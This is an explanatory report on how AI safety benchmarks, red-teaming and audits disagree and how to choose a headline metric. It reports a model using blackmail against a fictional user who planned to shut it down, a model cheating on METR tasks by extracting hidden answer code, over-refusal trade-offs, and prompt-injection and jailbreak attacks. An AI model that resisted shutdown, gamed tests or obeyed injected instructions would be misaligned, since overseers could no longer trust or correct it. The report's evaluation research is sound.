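# Choosing a single headline safety metric when AI evaluations and audits disagree

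## What is a headline safety metric, and what does it decide?

A headline safety metric is the one measure, or the one combined score, that carries the most weight when a company decides whether to release an AI model or makes public claims about the model's safety. This report covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write code and increasingly act for a user, with access to files, browsers and accounts. Nobody can tell how such a model will behave by inspecting its internals, so developers test it before release, in several ways and often with outside help. The results frequently conflict. A model can refuse nearly every dangerous request in one test and, in another, go through files that its user told it to leave alone. The company still has to make a single decision, and one score, or one rule for combining scores, often determines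 it.

### The tests behind the number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, the same for every model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to an exam that a student sits in class. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a typical safety benchmark, with about 24,000 prompts per language across twelve categories of hazard. A set of evaluator models flags the responses that break the rules. MLCommons publishes half the prompts for practice and keeps the other half private for the official test, because a model that has already seen the questions will score better than it should. A benchmark's metric aggregates performance into a single score (*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 2026), which makes a benchmark an obvious candidate for the headline metric.

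In red-teaming, people or programs search for a system's failures and change their attacks as they learn. A tester might ask a chatbot for malware, be refused, then break the request into harmless-looking pieces and keep trying until something works. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends red-teaming for exploring new risks, which developers can then measure more systematically. But the results are hard to repeat. CSET notes that they can depend on the testers' expertise, how well they work together and even their mood on the day.

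The usual metric for attacks is the attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks that a judge, human or automated, counts as successful. The rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, against an automated platform that adapts its attacks. On coding work, the rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% with ten attempts and about 99% with a hundred. The measured rates rose more slowly, which suggests that some targets were easy to attack successfully and others very hard. When the same model operated a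 computer with extended reasoning switched on, the rate stayed at 0% even after 200 attempts.

An audit is an examination of a model, the protections around it or the developer's procedures by a party outside the development team. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly. Under its definition, an audit involves both verification (confirming whether a particular claim is true) and evaluation against relevant standards, and it requires deep, secure access to information that the company doesn't publish. Most outside assessments today don't meet that definition because they rely on public information and public products. Even assessments with early access can be limited. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how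 evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more.

Safeguards are the protections a developer adds around a model, such as filters that block instructions for making a pathogen, monitoring of users and limits on who gets access. Evaluators can test a model without its safeguards, to find the most it could do if misused, or with them, to see what risk remains. The Frontier Model Forum treats these as separate kinds of evaluation, and readers need to know which kind produced a score. Either score is a proxy, because evaluators do not carry out real biological attacks to find out whether a model would help with one.

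### Three uses, three different questions

People use a headline metric for at least three purposes: deciding whether a model may be released, ranking models for a buyer, and informing the public. A metric can be good for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another.

To decide on release, the developer has to judge whether this model, with these safeguards, is safe enough for this deployment. That judgment needs a release threshold, the value of a measure at which the decision changes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes one common way of setting it, which is to compare the new model with one that the developer has already deemed safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that it poses no greater biological risk. This is a sensible test for release, at least where the benchmarks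 capture the abilities that matter, but a buyer learns very little from it. A weak model can pass because it can't do much, and may still leak customer records.

Nor is the release decision a plain yes or no. The developer can choose among at least five courses:

- release the model to everyone;
- restrict access, for instance to selected customers;
- add safeguards and test again;
- delay, as Anthropic did late in 2026 when, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused general releases so that safety measures could catch up;
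- withhold the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which in its safety chief's words "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported the statement).

One number can serve all five only if someone has assigned a course of action to each range of its values, because a single pass mark separates only two options.

A relative grade works well for a buyer comparing products. MLCommons grades each system by how often it gives a rule-breaking response relative to a reference system. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often, "Fair" means more than 1.5 times and "Poor" means more than 3 times. A "Good" system therefore breaks the rules on 1% to 3% of prompts if the reference system does so on 2%, but on 5% to 15% if the reference system's rate is 10%. This hardly matters to a buyer choosing between two chatbots, since both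 are graded against the same reference, but it matters a great deal for a release decision because the grade alone doesn't show how often the model will do harm. The exception is the top grade, "Excellent", which requires a rate below 0.1%. The benchmark also covers only single exchanges of one prompt and one response, so a company would learn little from it about the specific risks of an assistant that reads its email and moves its files.

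Attack success rates are also unreliable for ranking. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of rates is meaningful only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. If one developer reports the share of targets that fell to a single attempt and a competitor reports the share that fell to at least one of a hundred attempts, the first product will look far safer. But the number of attempts alone can produce a large gap, since the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. Both rates could still help the developers who measured them find flaws and check repairs.

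The public wants to know whether the industry is behaving responsibly and whether things are getting better. Most people will never choose between two models on technical grounds, and they have no vote on a release. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, addresses the public's questions with one letter grade per company. Seven experts review evidence on 37 indicators, from benchmark results to whistleblower protection. They assign grades in six domains, choosing their own weights, and the Institute averages their assessments. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed.

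Such a grade is easy to understand and to follow from one edition to the next. It can't settle whether a particular model should be released, because it describes companies, and a company with decent policies can still build a model it ought to withhold. Buyers also need more than a grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* tells purchasing and security teams to request current evaluation results, independent testing where available, and details of monitoring after deployment.

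It is sensible to decide what a metric is for before trusting its value. *From More to Better* (2026), on measurement in digital products, recommends that every evaluation have a clear role in decision-making. Some evaluations diagnose weaknesses so that engineers can fix them. Others act as guardrails, where a rare but damaging failure may be enough to block a launch even when average quality has improved. Problems arise when someone uses a diagnostic score as a guardrail, or a marketing grade as a release test, without checking that it suits the new purpose.

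### Why decision-makers want one number

Each additional evaluation makes the whole set harder to interpret, as *From More to Better* acknowledges. Many evaluators report every result and leave people to judge, but a decision-maker with forty results and no rule for weighing them can find support for almost any conclusion.

The greatest advantage of a single number is probably that a company can fix it in advance. Developers face competitors and launch dates, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. A threshold that the company wrote down before seeing the results is harder to argue away. In 2023 the UK government's emerging practices for AI developers included specifying risk thresholds beforehand, committing to particular protections at each one, and being prepared to pause development or deployment if those protections are not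 in place.

Outsiders can also check a headline metric. If a developer says that its model must resist 95% of a stated set of attacks, an auditor can rerun the attacks or inspect the records. The auditor has much less to check if an executive relies on an overall impression of forty results. But this advantage depends on disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) for an international network on AI measurement, urges evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust a result. NPR found that developers often disclose little about how they got the results in their reports on new models.

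A number also allows comparison over time, provided the test stays the same. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition for this reason. A developer that uses the same benchmark for several generations of a model can see whether safety is improving, at least until the models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

The drawback of a single number is that it depends on choices readers cannot see in it. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless requests. A model can fail by answering a harmful request or by over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they look harmful. Suppose that a cautious model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 60% and answers 99%. If nine-tenths of the items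 are harmless, the permissive model scores 95% and the cautious one 82%. If nine-tenths are harmful, the cautious model scores 96% and the permissive one 64%. The ranking depends on the mix of items, so whoever chose the mix also chose, perhaps without noticing, how much answering a harmful request should count against refusing a harmless one. A decision-maker may have good reasons for a particular weighting in a particular deployment, but needs to defend those reasons separately.

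### Three models and four scores

This difficulty grows when the scores come from different kinds of test. The models and scores in the table below are invented. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Resistance to prompt injection | Red-team attempts resisted | Audited tasks within permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
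| B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The refusal score comes from a benchmark of harmful requests. Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material a model reads, intended to make it act against its user. For example, a line in an email might tell an assistant to forward the whole inbox. The prompt injection and red-teaming scores are each 1 minus the attack success rate, so Model A's red-teaming score of 0.95 means that 5% of the red team's attempts succeeded. For the last column, an outside auditor gave each model tasks with stated permissions, such as reading the calendar but not sending mail, and recorded the share of tasks on which the model stayed within them.

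The first three measures rank the models A, B, C from safest to least safe, and the audit reverses that order. All four results can be correct, because a model that refuses nearly every harmful request may still overstep its permissions when the request is harmless. Model A answers 1% of harmful requests but oversteps its permissions on 60% of tasks, while Model C answers 25% and oversteps on 28%. Averaging the four scores and using only each model's lowest score put different models first, so which model ranks as safest depends on how the scores are combined.

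## How much do safety evaluations disagree?

In the invented example, the choice of test decided which model looked safest. The same thing happens with real models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared twelve models on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line:

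- In AgentHarm, a user asks the agent for something harmful that takes several steps, such as fraud. Li and colleagues used 50 tasks.
- AgentDojo tests resistance to prompt injection while the agent works in a simulated workplace. They used 50 attacks from each of five workspaces, including one for banking and one for travel.
- InjecAgent also tests resistance to prompt injection. They used 50 cases, half aimed at direct harm and half at stealing data, and chose the stronger of two attack settings because the weaker one almost never worked on most models.
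- ODCV-Bench involves no attacker. The agent has a performance target that it can reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. There are 40 scenarios in two versions each, which gave 78 to 80 usable runs per model. Li and colleagues took these scores from the benchmark's published results.

The table shows seven of the twelve models. Here, unlike in the invented table, a higher score is worse.

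| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 had the worst score of the twelve models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest rules on ODCV-Bench, but every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the easiest model to attack on InjecAgent but had the second-best score on ODCV-Bench. A company that chose its agent by AgentDojo alone would pick Grok, which came last or second to last on the other three tests.

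### Measuring agreement with Kendall's W

Individual reversals could be flukes, so Li and colleagues also measured agreement across all four rankings at once. They used Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. To compute it, one ranks the models on each test and adds up each model's ranks. If the tests agree, the totals lie far apart, because the same model comes first every time and the same model comes last. If they disagree, high and low ranks cancel out and the totals bunch together. With *m* tests and *n* models, and no ties,

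W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W equals 1 when every test gives the same order.

For example, three tests ranked the three invented models A, B, C and the audit ranked them C, B, A, so the rank totals for A, B and C are 6, 8 and 10. The average total is 8, the squared differences from it add up to S = 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and W is 96/384, or 0.25.

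That may look like modest agreement, but 0.25 is what four completely unrelated rankings would produce on average. The reason is that W depends on the average rank correlation between pairs of tests. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that measures how similarly two tests order the same models. If the average over all pairs is *r*, then

W = 1/m + (1 − 1/m)r.

When four tests have an average correlation of zero, W is 1/4. In the invented example, the average is zero because three pairs of tests agree perfectly and three are exactly opposed. Four unrelated tests would give the same W, so anyone who uses W should also look at the separate pairs.

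Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 for the eleven models with results on all four benchmarks. By the formula above, this corresponds to an average rank correlation of about −0.2, so the benchmarks disagreed slightly more than unrelated rankings typically would. The p-value was 0.94, so unrelated rankings would give a W at least this high 94% of the time, and the result is no evidence of agreement.

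### How well the result holds up

With only eleven models, a weak but real agreement could easily have gone undetected. W would have had to exceed about 0.46, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.28, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Sampling error adds to the disagreement. Ten of the eleven models scored between 4% and 20% on AgentHarm, and with only 50 tasks, even the best and worst of those ten have overlapping 95% confidence intervals (1% to 13% for GPT-5.4 and 11% to 33% for Kimi K2.5). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by a single task. The order of the ten is therefore partly luck, which lowers the agreement between tests even when they measure the same thing. But luck can't explain the largest reversals. On AgentDojo, the interval is 34% to 46% for Grok 4.20 and 98% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

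InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to the ranking because ten of the eleven models tie at 0%. W also depends on how these ties are handled. If tied models share a rank and the formula includes the standard correction for ties, the published scores give a W of 0.19 instead of 0.10, which is still below the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would average. Dropping InjecAgent also gives 0.19, below the 0.33 that three unrelated rankings would average. The ties therefore don't account for the disagreement.

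Removing AgentDojo has a much larger effect. The same calculation then gives a W of 0.57, well above 0.33. Most of that agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which ranks last of the eleven models on all three remaining tests. Among the other ten, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench have a rank correlation of only about 0.06. The low W therefore depends heavily on the AgentDojo scores, but even without them the tests agree on little besides Grok 4.20's very poor performance.

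The AgentDojo scores are also odd. Every attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on AgentDojo and none succeeded on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li and colleagues suggest that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, but then the InjecAgent attacks should have worked too. They also point out that AgentDojo's workspaces rank the models similarly, so a quirk of one workspace is an unlikely explanation. However, a fault in the attack set-or scoring could affect every workspace alike. It would be wise to have someone else rerun this part of the study before relying on it.

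The choice of judge is a smaller worry. GPT-5.4 judged every model's AgentHarm responses, including its own, and tied for the best score. Leniency towards itself might have moved it up a few places, but would not explain Grok's score of 74%. ODCV-Bench is less exposed to this bias because it uses four judges and excludes any from the same family as the model under test. Li and Fung helped create ODCV-Bench, so they are not neutral about its merits.

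Li and colleagues suggest that the four benchmarks may measure independent dimensions of safety. Their data are too limited to establish this, but they give good reason not to use any one of the benchmarks as a substitute for the others.

### A larger study of eight benchmarks

Testing more models makes it possible to see which benchmarks agree. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth, but none tests agents with tools.

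Item response theory comes from the study of human exams. A plain percentage treats every question alike, but some questions are harder than others, and some are better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. The theory estimates both properties for each question, together with the ability of each candidate. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the probability that a model passes an item is

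P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models on either side of that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance rises to 88% on an item with a discrimination of 2, but only to 62% on one with a discrimination of 0.5. "Ability" here means a tendency to give whatever response the benchmark rewards, which may be a refusal.

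This gave each model eight ability estimates, one per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of underlying traits that could account for the correlations between the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. If safety were a single trait, one factor should explain most of the variance.

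They call the first trait refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, so a model that does well on one nearly always does well on the other. Both correlate negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives models lower scores for refusing harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer could therefore improve its model's HarmBench score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, but the OR-Bench-Hard score would probably fall.

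The second trait, truthfulness, is whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, and it has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). The third, contextual harm, correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65 but lacks the same trade-off with over-refusal. The average correlation across all eight benchmarks is only 0.10 because strong positive correlations between some pairs largely cancel out strong negative correlations between others.

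The number of traits is uncertain. Some statistical criteria favour three and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a robust finding, which is enough to reject a single safety trait. Their sample of 192 models is also less varied than its size suggests, because 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family and related models often behave alike.

It is harder to be sure what the traits are, because the benchmarks in each group are similar in both content and scoring. All four in the refusal group use a language model as the judge. The two that define contextual harm, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two that rely on matching strings of text. Do-Not-Answer is designed to test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it groups with TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and neither uses a general language model as its judge. Some of the apparent structure of safety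 may therefore come from how the benchmarks are scored. Scoring can't explain all of it, because OR-Bench-Hard uses the same kind of judge as HarmBench and points in the opposite direction. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are right to warn that their names for the traits only summarise patterns in the data.

### Does the benchmark matter more than the set-up?

Part of the disagreement could come from the software around a model, called a scaffold, rather than from the tests. A scaffold might divide a task into steps or have several copies of the model check one another's work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses in total. Gringras registered the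 main plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and a hard one lowers every model's score without necessarily changing how the models rank. When the models answered directly, only 33.8% of responses on the sycophancy test were free of sycophancy, by far the lowest score of the four benchmarks. The 15.1% therefore shows that safety scores from different benchmarks aren't on a common scale, but doesn't by itself show that the benchmarks rank models differently.

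Results for individual models are more informative about ranking. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier summary of the same study, reports that under map-reduce the share of responses free of sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Claude's lead therefore shrank from 38 percentage points to about two. The average over all models barely moved, so the average alone would suggest that the scaffold made little difference. Scaffolding can account for a small share of the overall variation and still have very large effects on particular models.

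Gringras also estimated the reliability of a composite of the four benchmarks using a generalizability coefficient, G. It runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how far differences in composite scores reflect stable differences between models rather than the particular tests and conditions. G was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. Six models are too few to tell whether the composite is worthless or very reliable. The earlier summary put G at 0.000 and claimed that model rankings "reverse completely" from one benchmark to another, which was stronger than the revised figures support. Gringras now says, reasonably, that nobody should base a release decision on a composite with such uncertain reliability, though he has not proved that it is useless.

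Gringras also discloses a conflict of interest, since he built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. The overall 7.3-percentage-point fall in scores under map-reduce persists when he leaves Opus out, but he asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model.

### When developers tested each other's models

Developers met a similar problem in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The models are now old, but the exercise shows that two companies with serious testing programmes could get mixed results even when they tried to cooperate. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models did best at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones. They did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini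 at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. In tests for scheming, the best results came from o3 and Sonnet 4, one model from each company.

OpenAI tested models for hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as facts, by asking them factual questions without letting them browse the web. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and hallucinated more. Which behaviour is safer depends on the measure used. For example, a cautious model might decline 70 of 100 hard questions and get 15 of its 30 answers wrong, while a bolder one declines 10 and gets 40 of its 90 answers wrong. The cautious model makes errors on 15% of the questions and the bolder one on 40%. But when the cautious model answers, it is wrong 50% of the time, against 44% for the bolder one. It also gives only 15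 correct answers, compared with 50. For medical advice to the public, the share of all questions answered wrongly might matter most. A researcher who will check every answer may care more about the number of correct ones.

These invented figures show that the same set of answers can produce two opposite rankings. A company that reports only errors per question will favour models that decline often, so it should also report the share of questions declined.

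OpenAI rightly warned against exact comparisons, since it knew its own models better and human testers had originally developed some of the test conversations against those models. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models scored about the same as o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader. Anthropic's half of the exercise covered largely different topics. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) concentrated on sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, support for human misuse, and models' capacity to undermine safety evaluations and oversight. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards for the tests, so neither set of results describes the products that customers used. The two reports complement each other, but comparing them can't verify their results the way repeating the same test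 would.

### Where tests agree

Tests agree best when they measure the same underlying property by similar methods. For example, the correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is 0.89. Li and colleagues also compared model rankings across AgentDojo's five workspaces. Among four of the workspaces, the rank correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92, which means that two workspaces put roughly 88% to 96% of pairs of models in the same order. The fifth agreed much less with the others, but only five models completed it.

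High agreement of this kind suggests that chance errors are small, but it is weaker evidence that either test is right, because two tests with the same flaw will also agree. If a judge misclassifies long, evasive answers as refusals, every benchmark that uses the judge may overrate the same models.

Safety evaluations can disagree even when they are labeled as testing the same thing. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection and score it by fixed rules, yet three models failed completely on one and not at all on the other. Do-Not-Answer was built to test refusals but behaves more like a test of truthfulness. Even the same test can give different results when different groups run it. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model in 2024 and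 got different scores. The institutes traced the difference to how each had extracted the answers and how long it had let the model's responses run.

There is little reason to expect tests of different properties to agree, and models that do well on refusal tests tend to do worse on over-refusal tests. A company choosing tests before a release can use a second refusal benchmark mainly to check the first. A test of over-refusal, truthfulness or behaviour with tools is much more likely to reveal a problem that the first benchmark missed.

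## Why do evaluations of the same model disagree?

Suppose a developer finds that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, while an outside team finds that the model can give expert help with a biological weapon. Both may be right. An analyst faced with such a conflict should check the six possible causes below, in order. Reading the reports carefully is often enough to identify the first ones, but identifying the last usually takes new experiments.

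1. The teams tested different objects, such as two versions of the model, or one version with and without its safeguards.
2. The tests measured different properties.
3. One team tried harder than the other.
4. The teams scored the same behaviour differently.
5. The difference is due to chance.
6. The model recognised one of the tests as a test and changed its behaviour.

Some of these reasons mean the results are compatible after all, while others leave a real disagreement about how the model behaves or which result should count.

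### Different versions, tools and safeguards

Evaluations of the same model may test different versions of it. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final version and to one labelled "railfree", presumably with fewer restrictions. The software around a model, called a scaffold, can also change the results. In Gringras's study, one scaffold almost erased Claude Opus 4.6's large lead over Llama 4 on sycophancy.

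Often the most important question is whether the safeguards were on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, since either alone can mislead. Even safeguards that work well in the product don't rule out harm, because someone may get round them by a jailbreak, by retraining the model or by stealing it. The two results can combine in four ways:

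| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Low risk, probably even if anyone can download the model |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but refusals need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | May be safe as a restricted online service, but not as a download |
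| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

The results in the opening example don't conflict if the outside team tested the model without safeguards and the developer tested it with them. In that case, the model has a dangerous ability that the safeguards usually block. The developer might reasonably offer the model as a restricted service if it also protects the model from theft.

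However, the label "without safeguards" needs checking, because a model described this way may still refuse requests. A developer may train a model to refuse alongside its other training, so a version that never refuses may not exist unless the developer builds one for testing. Bowen and colleagues found that some models Meta had tested for cybersecurity "without guardrails" still refused requests. A low score from such a model could reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

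If two teams tested different versions of a model, or tested it with different tools or safeguards, that difference is usually enough to explain why their results disagree. Before deciding on a release, an analyst needs to know which version customers will get. If neither team tested that version with its actual tools and safeguards, neither result is enough to support the decision.

### Different properties under one label

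Tests with the same label can have different constructs, meaning the properties their designers want to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks and found that many were innocuous. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable to answer. A model that answers all ten looks very unsafe on this test, but it could do well on a test made up of requests for malware.

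The same problem affects tests of scheming. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that the user planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 responded with blackmail. The lead author, Aengus Lynch, explained that the researchers had closed off the model's milder options one by one until the harmful one looked best. The experiment therefore shows that the model can resort to blackmail under contrived pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. If another team read 100,000 ordinary conversations and found no blackmail, the two results would be compatible.

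In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, criticised many scheming evaluations for lacking hypotheses and control conditions, though it accepts that its criticisms don't apply to every study. Its researchers want to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. Researchers who design such tests reply that extreme scenarios reveal dangers that nobody would otherwise look for. Both sides have a point, because a single case can show that a behaviour is possible, but showing that it is rare requires a sample of realistic situations.

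When evaluations measure different things, their results don't contradict each other, but choosing a headline metric may be just as hard. A model might rarely misbehave in ordinary use and still do something terrible under pressure, and the company has to decide how much weight to give each finding.

### More attempts, more failures

The 98% refusal rate in the opening example doesn't show what happens when a user keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

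1 − 0.98^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of answering any request on each independent attempt, the chance that it answers a given request at least once is 18% after ten attempts and about 87% after a hundred. But the model would have the same refusal rate if it always answered 2% of the requests and never answered the others, and a hundred attempts at each request would then still succeed on only 2% of them. A 2% success rate on single attempts is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 2% to about 87% after a hundred, and an analyst needs the results for each request to narrow that range.

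Chouldechova and colleagues show how easily comparing attacks with different numbers of attempts can mislead. An earlier study had reported that one method of attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2, an old Meta model, and a rival method on 31%. For their own method, the earlier researchers had generated 392 responses per request and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. They had generated only one response per request for the rival. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by survival after two years and the old one by survival after three.

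One recommendation for making attack success rates comparable is that testers define what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker has and what resources the attacker can use, and that they count successes in the same way. The requests and the judge must also fit those definitions. If either doesn't, a large sample won't correct the problem.

In one study, researchers sent undisguised harmful requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model, up to 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, the judge rated at least one response harmful. An earlier study reported a rate of 88% on Llama 2 for its best specialised jailbreak. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent power of sophisticated attacks comes from repetition.

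Evaluations can also disagree because their questioners differ in skill. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) studied SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model questions the model under test over several turns and another model grades the conversation. More capable questioners produced lower safety scores. They also changed the gaps between the tested models' scores, so comparing two models doesn't cancel out the questioner's influence.

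A difference in effort explains why one team found failures and the other didn't, but the failures are still real. Fifty unsuccessful attempts by a novice don't refute one success by an expert. The remaining question is how much time and skill real attackers will have.

### How scoring changes the result

Two teams with identical records of what a model did can still reach different scores. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The time horizon measures ability rather than safety, but it bears on release decisions because a model that can do long research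 tasks alone may pose new risks.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40.
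- If METR discards them, it is about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its behaviour are the same in each. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success gives a model as much credit for finding an answer key as for doing the work. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

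METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model didn't meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is reasonable when one measure fails, but it makes an outside evaluation depend partly on the developer's own numbers. For many safety decisions, the cheating itself may be the more important finding. METR detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it cautions that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate.

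Errors by a judge can create a difference between models that are equally safe. If a judge catches a share *t* of the successful attacks and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failed ones, and the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks but mislabels 30% of failed ones as successful. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%. The researchers recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system because its overall accuracy would hide this difference.

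Some judges also miss serious failures. Gautam and colleagues compared several judges with a version of GPT-5. Of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated as serious failures, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or harmless. The figure was about 10% for the two largest local judges and 4% for GPT-5 itself when it graded a second time.

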